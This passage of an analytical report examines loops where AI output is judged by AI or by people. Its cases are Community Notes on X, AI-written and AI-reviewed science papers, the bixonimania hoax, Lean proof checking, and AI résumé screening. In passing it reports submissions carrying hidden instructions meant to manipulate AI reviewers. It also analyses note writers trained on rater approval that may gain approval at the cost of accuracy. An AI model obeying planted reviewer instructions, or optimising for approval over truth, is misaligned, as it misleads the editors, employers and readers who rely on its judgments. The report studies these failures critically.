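| Study | Period | Notes compared | AI notes that appeared | Human notes that appeared |
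|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | All | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | All | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | On the same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, which probably helps them in the first two rows. They were at a disadvantage in the third row because, on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes, and the human notes collected a median of 51 ratings compared with 22. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. When one person rated both kinds of note on a post, the two ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases, the AI note did better in 15.8%, and the human note did better in 13.2%. Raters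 seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones, but the gap is much smaller than R Street's figures suggest.

### Hours to approve a correction

Writing notes faster removes only part of the delay. In June, half of the posts in the Community Writer's broadest feed were at least 185 minutes old when they entered it, because users first had to ask about them. After a note is written, raters still have to agree on it. R Street found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a first verdict after they were written and human notes took 6.3 hours, a difference that could be due to chance. One note in ten took about 45 hours or longer. By early 2026, the median for both had fallen to about five hours.

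Together the two steps typically take eight or nine hours, and much of a post's audience may have seen it by then. Slaughter and colleagues, whom Miller and colleagues cite, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Suppose half of a post's remaining reposts happen in every three-hour period. A note that appears after nine hours can affect only the last 12.5% of reposts, so it prevents about 6% of the total. A note that appears after three hours would prevent 23%. The three-hour halving time is an assumption, and posts differ a lot, but the calculation shows how much delay can reduce the effect of even an excellent note.

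In November 2025, X responded to criticism of slow notes by testing a new way of scoring them, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Community Writer also got faster. In June it wrote the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer had proposed one.

A note also corrects only the post it appears under. Chuai and colleagues found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the user who posted it would delete the post, but copies elsewhere stay up. Li, De and colleagues proposed reusing approved notes on similar posts, but warned that notes on posts that don't need them could damage trust.

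### Too many notes for the raters

Most notes never get a decision, a problem that predates AI writers. Fortune (2025) reported in July that more than 90% of notes were never published. Of the notes from September to March, 71.5% of those written by AI and 79.5% of those written by people were still waiting for a decision when R Street collected its data.

The number of people who rate regularly is uncertain. About 1.4 million people had enrolled by March 2026, but some may never rate anything. In 2024, 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note, according to Indicator, but writers are not the same group as raters. Li and Bakker's sample of under 3,000 notes contained ratings from 42,521 people, so at least that many people have rated notes.

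Raters concentrate on a small share of notes, usually those on posts that many people see. Adding notes on obscure posts therefore mostly adds to the backlog, even though the total number of ratings looks sufficient. R Street counted 33.6 million ratings on about 424,000 notes, an average of 79 per note, and a note needs only ten.

The main reply to the worry about volume is that AI notes need fewer ratings for each note that appears. R Street calculates 304 ratings for each AI note that appeared and 908 for each human one. In June the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of visible notes, so each of its visible notes took about a quarter as many ratings as one from other writers. X also limits how fast a writer with poor approval can submit notes.

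R Street estimates that 7,040 AI notes lacked only ratings, and that about 6,193 of them would appear if people rated them. The second figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that reached a verdict. Raters may have skipped some because they were weak or pointless. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was "Note not needed", which they selected in 50.6% of unfavourable ratings. Some of these notes fact-checked jokes. R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours on unnecessary AI notes.

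X's attempt to get more from each volunteer has not solved the problem. Since February 2026, experienced contributors can request a Collaborative Note, which Grok drafts and then revises using people's ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, most when the accepted suggestions challenged a main claim, commented on whether the note was needed or fixed its wording. Yet only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes appeared. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each new version has to collect its ratings from the start, and only 40.9% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

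When raters can't keep up, the notes stay hidden. This is safer than Grokipedia's arrangement, in which text can go online before any person has checked it, but it leaves the misleading posts uncorrected.

### Notes that convince both sides and are wrong

A false note can spread even if raters don't approve it. In October 2025 an AI writer drafted a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the video was recent and raters never approved the note. But contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself. Raters also blocked a note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021 and another that called him a private citizen.

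These cases show that raters catch some errors, but the errors they miss are the more serious risk. The scoring rule filters out notes that appeal to only one side. If a false note convinces the left and the right equally, its viewpoint term is zero and its helpfulness is 0.50, the same as for a true note. For example, people of any politics could make the same mistake about the date of a video. Raters who judge a note only by its links also add little independent evidence, even if there are many of them and they disagree widely on other subjects.

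Li and Bakker found that raters credited AI notes with better sources and more neutral language. But among ratings that were not fully favourable, raters tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%, a difference that could be due to chance). The advantage of AI notes may therefore lie more in presentation than in accuracy, though these tags are a weak measure of accuracy because they record what raters believed.

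Defenders of AI notes can point to the sources they cite. Among cited websites with a rating for factual reporting, those in AI notes scored 3.48 out of 5 and those in human notes 3.21. AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often. Human notes linked more often to posts on X, and 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok's pages there, so human writers are not always independent of AI either.

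This defence depends on someone continuing to do the reporting. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought community systems could cover more claims than they could, but pointed to the systems' uneven quality, bias and slow publication. If platforms replace these professionals with notes, AI writers will have fewer professional fact-checks to cite.

Li, De and colleagues suggested giving raters two AI systems, one arguing for a note and the other against it. This could expose a bad source quickly, although both systems might miss the same error. An audit by Allen and colleagues found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates AI writers and covers a subject with many authoritative sources. R Street, Miller and colleagues, and Li and Bakker measured approval, speed and sources, but these measures can't replace an accuracy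 audit. If experts who could not see the ratings checked 400 randomly chosen AI notes that had appeared on posts, they could estimate an error rate near 3% to within about 1.7 percentage points.

### Writers trained on approval

The Community Writer already learns from the people who judge it. SpaceXAI trained one of its two Grok versions on what raters had found helpful, and trained another model to reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't approve. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar method in 2025, called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". In it, a model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, calculates the resulting helpfulness score and uses it as the reward in training. The writer moves towards whatever its judges approve, as with the biased filters in model training.

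Training an AI writer on raters' approval can raise its approval rate while making the notes that appear less accurate. Suppose the AI submits 100 notes, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Raters approve 20% of the right notes and 10% of the wrong ones, so 18 right notes and 1 wrong note appear. If training then makes the wrong notes as convincing as the right ones, 18 right notes and 2 wrong ones appear. The approval rate has risen from 19% to 20%, and the share of visible notes that are wrong has risen from about 5% to 10%.

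X's limits put the same pressure on writers that aren't trained this way. A developer who raises the hit rate from 10% to 20% may publish ten times as many notes. The developer can do this by making notes more accurate, but also by smoothing the wording or choosing easier topics. The Community Writer's first filter learns which posts have received approved notes, so it can steer the writer away from subjects on which raters seldom agree. In June this filter reduced the broadest feed's coverage of posts with approved human notes from 73.4% to 55.8%.

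Supporters of the design reply that people rate each new note, so the verdict is not fixed in the model, and that raters can learn to recognise a misleading style while competing writers can propose something better. R Street also found that 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects appeared, compared with 5.7% of human ones, so AI writers have not limited themselves to uncontroversial topics. To prevent blandness, Li, De and colleagues proposed rewarding notes for new approaches as well as for predicted approval.

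The Community Writer's own success could weaken this reply, most of all the part about competition. In June, 30% of posts with an approved note had no AI proposal, so people were still finding and correcting things that the AI writers had missed or passed over. But 42% had notes only from AI, so the raters' feedback on those posts concerns only AI writing, and most of it goes to one company's system. One of the Community Writer's filters already works entirely from such feedback. It compares each draft with the system's own last 100 approved notes and its last 100 rejected or withdrawn ones, and uses no notes written by people.

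## Scientific papers written and reviewed by AI

On Community Notes, people make the final judgment. Scientific peer review is also supposed to rely on human judgment, with researchers reading a manuscript and advising a journal or conference on whether to publish it. But reviewers work alone, and nobody sees whether they read the manuscript or pasted it into a chatbot. If a reviewer used a chatbot and the manuscript was partly written by one, AI is selecting AI output. The loop is complete when an AI literature tool summarises the accepted paper for the next author, who may ask a chatbot to draft an introduction from that summary.

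### One review in five

The best figures come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. The detector, made by his company, Pangram, sorts texts into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. When Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, it labelled no human review fully AI-generated.

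Pangram sells this detector, and there is little independent evidence for the 21% figure. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports Pangram's results for 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-written. The detector labelled 50 of them fully AI-generated and two fully human. This mostly matches the accusations, but those were suspicions, not proof. In *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the blogger r02b notes that the detector seems to have missed some obvious chatbot reviews, so the true share could be higher. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a chatbot could not read the figures that filled it.

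AI scores also matched the conference's decisions less closely than human scores did. *Stop Automating Peer Review* compared them on 8,015 papers that had at least one review of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the AI reviews were worse, because the decision-makers had read all the reviews and may have ignored those that sounded like a chatbot.

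In November 2025, ICLR (2025) reminded reviewers that they had to disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for what it wrote. Those who posted false claims or invented references risked having their own submissions rejected. The organisers could not read all of the more than 75,000 reviews. According to ICLR's later retrospective, they ran two detectors and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews for a group of papers, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs then decided whether those reviews were poor. This process spares reviewers who used AI sensibly, but a fluent review with a wrong technical objection may still pass, since a chair has to know the paper well to notice the mistake.

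### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes make up references, one of the few AI errors that software can look for in every manuscript. ICLR's system extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references and programme chairs checked them again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference and let its authors appeal. In total, it rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without a decision on their merits, for violations of all kinds, and says invented references partly explain the high number.

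For this one type of error, the check does well on most of the five properties. The databases don't share the chatbot's errors, the software can handle the volume, and the correction comes before publication. But the check only shows that a source exists. A reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim would pass, and Wiki Education found that chatbot text on Wikipedia often had this problem.

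Invented references get into published papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the Journal of Medical Ethics published an article by a high school student in September and retracted it about eight months later, on 28 May. The student had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references. Looking them up would have revealed the problem, which suggests that nobody involved in the review did so.

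### What AI reviewers find and miss

Some conferences now use AI reviewers openly. AAAI, another large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system reviewed the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Reviewing them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The system assessed each paper in five stages, two of which could run code to test the paper's mathematics and code. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews were labelled as AI-generated, contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

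In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They also rated the AI reviews as more likely to contain technical errors and to exaggerate small problems. Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had caught something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from AI, so these figures measure opinion more than accuracy.

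In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), experts judged accuracy more directly. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

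Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms, while two human reviewers overlapped on only 3.1%. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human does. The AI reviewers also shared weaknesses, such as a poor grasp of normal practice in specialised fields. If several reject a sound method for this reason, an editor could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation that the method is flawed.

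Human reviewers hardly overlap in the problems they find, so there must be many problems that none of them has found. Kim and colleagues also cite two experiments at the conference NeurIPS in which separate committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Human review is an independent but noisy signal, and AI reviewers don't have to be very good to add something to it.

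All 82 papers had eventually been published, so the study can't show how well AI reviewers would stop a bad paper. The study does show that an AI reviewer can get information from outside the text. One AI reviewer argued that a paper's software would fail under certain conditions, ran the relevant code and reported a crash, which is an external signal in the strict sense.

### A conference with AI on both sides

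Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Each paper had an AI system as its first author, and people could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers received 253 complete submissions. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each one from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 were then reviewed by a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers based on both the AI and human reviews.

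The AI reviewers' scores differed widely, averaging 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human expert by an average of 0.91 points, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73, on a scale where the largest possible difference is five. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while its human reviewer suspected that the authors had shown only the favourable results. Averaging the scores gives little protection against such a lenient reviewer, because a paper that GPT-5 and Claude each scored 3 would still have reached the human stage if Gemini gave it a 6.

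The reviewers did find real errors. All three noticed that one paper's abstract didn't match its contents, and one found a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate program flagged possibly invented references in 142 of the 253 submissions, or 56%, because its searches failed to find them. ICLR's false alarms suggest that the true number is lower. Another program found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and neither was accepted.

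Human experts assessed only the papers that the AI reviewers liked, so nobody knows how many of the other 174 were good. An unusual idea that all three systems misunderstood would never have reached a human reviewer. The experts found some of the papers they read technically correct but uncreative, which could be the fault of the AI authors, the AI reviewers or both. Sending experts a random sample of the rejected papers would have helped separate these explanations.

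In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Two studies are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But they had worked on the same questions themselves, as hardly any reviewers have, so they could notice weaknesses that someone with a few hours might miss.

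### A disease with no patients

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease to show students how false information enters language models. They called it bixonimania and described it as a darkening of the skin around the eyes caused by blue light from screens. They wrote two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it.

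The preprints were full of warnings. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that the text stated outright that the paper was made up. Its funders included the "Galactic Triad". Even the abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) contained a clue, because it claimed that volunteers were exposed to blue light of 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.

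Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shape a model, but these answers came within weeks of the first posts, which fits retrieval better than training. When she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They named bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens.

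The error then entered the scientific literature. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, a real condition. One sentence called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this condition and cited a preprint. Osmanovic Thunström says this citation made chatbots treat bixonimania as more credible, though she gives no measurements. ICLR's reference check would not have caught the error, because the preprint existed and someone had to open it to see the problem.

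The false claim took much longer to correct than to spread. Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Futurism reports that the retraction followed an inquiry from the journal *Nature*, which was preparing a news article about the experiment. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), says that the article contains three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and that the editors no longer trust the work. The authors disagree with the decision. The notice doesn't say that they used AI, and it identifies no error in the patient data. The retraction removed that data along with the false sentence.

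The preprint server withdrew *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the paper with the impossible blue light, on 10 April 2026, after 23 months online. Chatbots were also slow to give consistently correct answers. ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* in March 2026 was that the condition was probably made up, but a few days later its answer was that the disease was real. According to aicentral, news of the hoax also led to a false claim in a popular thread in May that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, when that number was OpenAI's estimate of all the health questions people ask ChatGPT in a day.

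By then, all the checks inside publishing had failed, although the fabrication was obvious to anyone who read the preprint. A careful forger would not leave such clues. The case also depends on one sentence in one article, so it can't show how often invented findings reach journals.

### Delay and coverage compared

Peer review can stop an error before publication, but preprints and AI search have weakened this advantage. Kim and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate of 100 to 160 days between submission and publication at major journals. If researchers post a preprint when they submit the paper, a chatbot can repeat its claims months before the reviewers finish.

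Replication, in which other researchers repeat the work, is more independent because it produces new data. But it could not have exposed the problem with the sentence about bixonimania until somebody tried to recruit patients. It is also expensive, so most findings are never replicated, and even a clear result may have little effect. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity for the publisher Taylor & Francis, gives an example in his essay *When Errors Become Consensus*. In 1865 the chemist Justus von Liebig was selling a meat extract on the theory that protein powers the muscles. That year, two scientists climbed a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet, and their measurements contradicted him, but the product and the theory stayed popular for decades.

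The retractions described here came after very different delays, and these individual cases can't be averaged into a general figure. The Journal of Cosmetic Dermatology retracted a review of skin treatments after 89 days at its authors' request. *RETRACTION* (2026) explains that they had included a study of the wrong condition in their analysis, which distorted the combined result. At the other extreme, a 2020 paper on sun-damaged skin in mice was retracted after about six years because Li, Matsumoto and colleagues could not supply the original images for an edited figure (*RETRACTED*, 2026).

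Coverage, the share of bad articles that get retracted, is even harder to judge. From its start in 2009 to April 2026, Cureus published 108,394 articles and retracted 227, or 0.2%. The journal presents this rate as a sign of care, but the rate would be the same if 2% of its articles deserved retraction and it had found only a tenth of them.

A retraction works best before anyone has built on the paper. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a journal article about a made-up case of a man with his heart in his abdomen. The journal retracted the article a week after press coverage, when no one had cited it. By contrast, Hu describes a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Papers and textbooks were still citing the trial favourably 11 years later. There were more than 100 such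 citations, and almost none mentioned the retraction.

| Signal | Delay | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human peer review | Roughly three to five months at major journals | Weak methods and exaggerated conclusions | Invented data, sources nobody opens |
| Automatic reference check | Before acceptance | Sources that don't exist | Real sources that don't support the claim |
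| Replication | Often years | Results that don't recur | Anything nobody repeats |
| Retraction | Three months to six years in these cases | Problems that somebody reports and an editor confirms | Problems nobody reports |
| Machine-checked proof | Minutes or hours once a formal proof exists | Gaps in a mathematical argument | Wrong definitions, facts about the world |

### What a proof checker settles

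Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually strictly in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how fluent the writing is. An AI model can also try thousands of proofs, because checking each one takes little computation.

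On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the results without them could contain errors. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, checking all of them would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. With a Lean proof, the expert no longer has to check the argument line by line but must still check that the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim.

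That remaining task is easy to underestimate. Suppose a manuscript contains a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof uses 2m and 2n for the numbers and 2(m + n) for their sum, where m and n are meant to be whole numbers. If the definition of "even" accidentally allows m and n to be fractions, 3 counts as even because it equals 2 × 1.5. Lean will still accept the proof, which is valid, but the theorem is now trivial because every whole number counts as even. The same kind of mistake could be hard to notice in a research paper with twenty definitions.

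Lean also lets an author add axioms or leave a gap marked as unfinished. It tracks both, but a reader has to check for them. A valid proof may still be of little use. The kernel can't check whether a theorem is new or interesting, or whether the manuscript properly credits the people whose ideas it uses.

Proof checkers are much more limited outside mathematics. One could confirm that a formula for comparing two groups of patients is correct, but not that the patients existed. The fictional bixonimania trial could have contained flawless statistics. Formal proof removes one kind of error almost completely in mathematics, but most of science still relies on measurements that people have to make and report honestly.

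### Whether correction can keep up

Hu argues that science can no longer correct itself fast enough. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake or worthless articles, have increased their output exponentially, and language models repeat published errors without accounting for retractions. He calls the result "synthetic consensus", in which a claim looks well supported because so many texts repeat it. He discloses that he is involved in two of the initiatives he recommends as remedies. His evidence that the supply of paper-mill articles is growing fast is stronger than his evidence for recursion through AI, which comes mainly from the model-collapse experiments.

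Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, puts a similar claim into a formula:

R(t) = dC/dt − dV/dt

Here V is the amount of new material and C is the capacity to validate it. A negative R means that new material is growing faster than the capacity to validate it, and Singh expects standards to break down if this persists. The paper contains no data. The formula also compares only growth rates, so a field with plenty of spare reviewers could have a negative R for years without harm.

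The figures from AAAI show how hard it would be to measure whether checking keeps up with submissions. Submissions doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the committee nearly tripled, so the number of papers per member fell from roughly 1.5 to 1.1. By head count, checking more than kept up. However, Biswas and colleagues warn that conferences have to recruit less experienced reviewers as they grow, and some members may let a chatbot do their reviewing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers at ICML, another large conference. If each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer must write about 5.5 on average.

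AI tools also clearly raise checking capacity. They reviewed all of AAAI's papers in a day and found problems that people had missed. But they don't raise capacity equally for all errors. In the earlier model, checkers remove a fixed share of errors each cycle. If uncorrected errors double each cycle and AI review removes 60% of inconsistent numbers, 100 of them shrink to about 33 after five cycles. If it removes only 10% of invented measurements, 100 of those grow to about 1,890. These rates are made up, since no one has measured them for scientific papers, but whenever a checker is much better at catching one kind of error than another, the kind it catches less often would make up a growing share of the total.

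Authors' own use of AI reviewers has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues offer their AI reviewer as a free service to authors who want feedback before they submit. Suppose a manuscript has ten errors and the tool can find six of them. The authors fix those six, which improves the paper. If the conference then runs the same tool, it reports no errors, though four remain. To get information from an AI reviewer, a conference would need one that authors can't consult in advance, or one that does something different, such as rerunning the experiments.

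Making better use of existing corrections would take less work. Hu notes that databases of retracted papers already exist, but publishers use them unevenly and AI models mostly don't use them. Software could compare every reference in a submission with such a database, as ICLR checked whether references existed, and literature tools could do the same before they summarise a paper. Such checks would have flagged the omega-3 trial at any time after 2008, but they would not have helped with bixonimania until *Nature* started asking questions.

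## Job applications written and screened by AI

Many applicants now write their résumés and cover letters with language models, and employers increasingly use language models to decide whom to interview. This becomes a loop when applicants imitate the applications that succeed, or when an employer retrains its screening system on the people that system selected. An employer can check its choices against job performance, but only for the people it hires, and usually months later. It never sees how the other applicants would have done, so it can rarely correct the mistake of rejecting a good one.

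### How strongly models prefer their own writing

Many search rankers favour machine-written pages, and AI screeners similarly favour machine-written résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one. The same model then saw the old and new summaries in random order and chose the one it rated stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so qualifications gave no reason to prefer either.

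The researchers measured bias as the percentage of times a model chose its own summary minus the percentage of times it chose the human one. After they adjusted for length, tone and other features of the text, the bias was 67 to 82 points in five large models. GPT-4o had the highest bias, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Two smaller models had biases of 12 and 28 points, and the smallest did not favour its own writing.

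The AI summaries may have been better in ways that the adjustment missed. To check this, Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 each consistently chose its own summary even when people preferred the human-written one, although this test had only about 90 human judgments per model.

A comparison with human writing also can't show whether a model prefers its own text or AI text in general. When the three models compared their own summaries with one another's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 15.5 points, LLaMA showed little preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's. Measured against human judgments, none of the three had a statistically significant bias towards its own summaries. Most of the effect therefore looks like a preference for AI writing in general.

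To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues simulated competitions in which five candidates each entered twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the screening model. The model then shortlisted four of the ten résumés. Across 24 occupations, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The gaps in real hiring are probably smaller, because every candidate in the simulation competed against another version of their own résumé.

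*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and assumed that every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, the average scores of the models whose letters scored highest and lowest differed by almost one point. When they also saw the CV, the strongest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

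Even a small preference can matter near the cut-off. When everyone used the same model, around two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place in the top half. About 1.8 more did in the worst case, where the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a free model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. Pagan and colleagues did not compare the scores with recruiters' judgments, and none of the candidates had really applied for these jobs. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also reports that AI polishing is among the changes that most disturb screening decisions when competence stays the same.

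In one of two remedies Xu and colleagues tried, they told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text. This reduced LLaMA's bias from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61. Some bias may remain because a model can favour a style without recognising its source. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the letters explained their scores almost as well as the identity of the model that wrote them.

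The other remedy was a majority vote among the screener and two small models with little bias, which reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30 points. Much of this reduction would have occurred even if coin tosses had replaced the two small models. If GPT-4o chooses its own summary 91% of the time and coin tosses determine the other two votes, that summary wins 70.5% of the time, a bias of 41 points. Xu and colleagues report the remaining bias, but not whether the vote chose better candidates.

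### What a tailored letter used to reveal

Even an unbiased screener is useless if applications contain no information about who will do the job well. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this problem on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18 on how well they fitted the job description.

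Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was what economists call a costly signal. Freelancers who spent more time on an application wrote more closely tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not see the time spent, but they could infer it from the proposal.

| Measured on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
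| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut worth as much to employers as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per point of tailoring | +1.7 points | None detected |

Proposals became more tailored, but tailoring stopped predicting good work. Employers still paid for tailoring, but less than before, and they gave more weight to reputation. The time freelancers spent on an application still predicted good work almost as well as before, so they still differed in how much care they took. But among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored on average.

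The five-star results come only from freelancers who got the job. If an employer hired someone with a weak proposal, that person may have had other strengths, which would make proposals look less informative than they were. Galdin and Silbert think their estimates for the earlier period are too low for this reason.

The paper's most quoted figures are from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to data from before ChatGPT and then removed written proposals as a source of information. In the simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because wages fell by 5%. The simulation assumes a bigger change than the one measured, since real employers still gave proposals some weight.

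Employers on Freelancer.com chose freelancers themselves, and the site's ranking of applicants ignored the proposal text. An AI screener could make matters worse by rewarding tailoring that is no longer informative. When Pagan and colleagues showed screeners only the cover letter, they rewarded its similarity to the job advertisement far more than any other feature. Freelancer.com's employers began to discount tailoring soon after ChatGPT's release, but an AI screener may not do so unless someone retrains it on outcomes or instructs it to.

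### Why a second AI screener adds little

An employer might hope that a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. This depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions using the measure

agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both got wrong

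Counting only questions that both models got wrong prevents two accurate models from looking alike just because they are accurate. The 60% figure given earlier is the average for 71 models on one set of questions, where random wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Across 349 models on a harder set, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models can often agree on wrong answers without sharing a hidden flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that raw agreement also depends on the number of answers and on how tempting the wrong ones are. This may partly explain an extreme result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Tempting wrong answers still mislead a panel of models, whatever makes them tempting. A majority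 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They rated 450 of the pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. By the formula used earlier for correlated sources, two such screeners are equivalent to 2/(1 + 0.65), or about 1.2, independent ones, and any number of them is equivalent to at most about 1.5. The true correlation may be lower, because a mistake in a human rating makes all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

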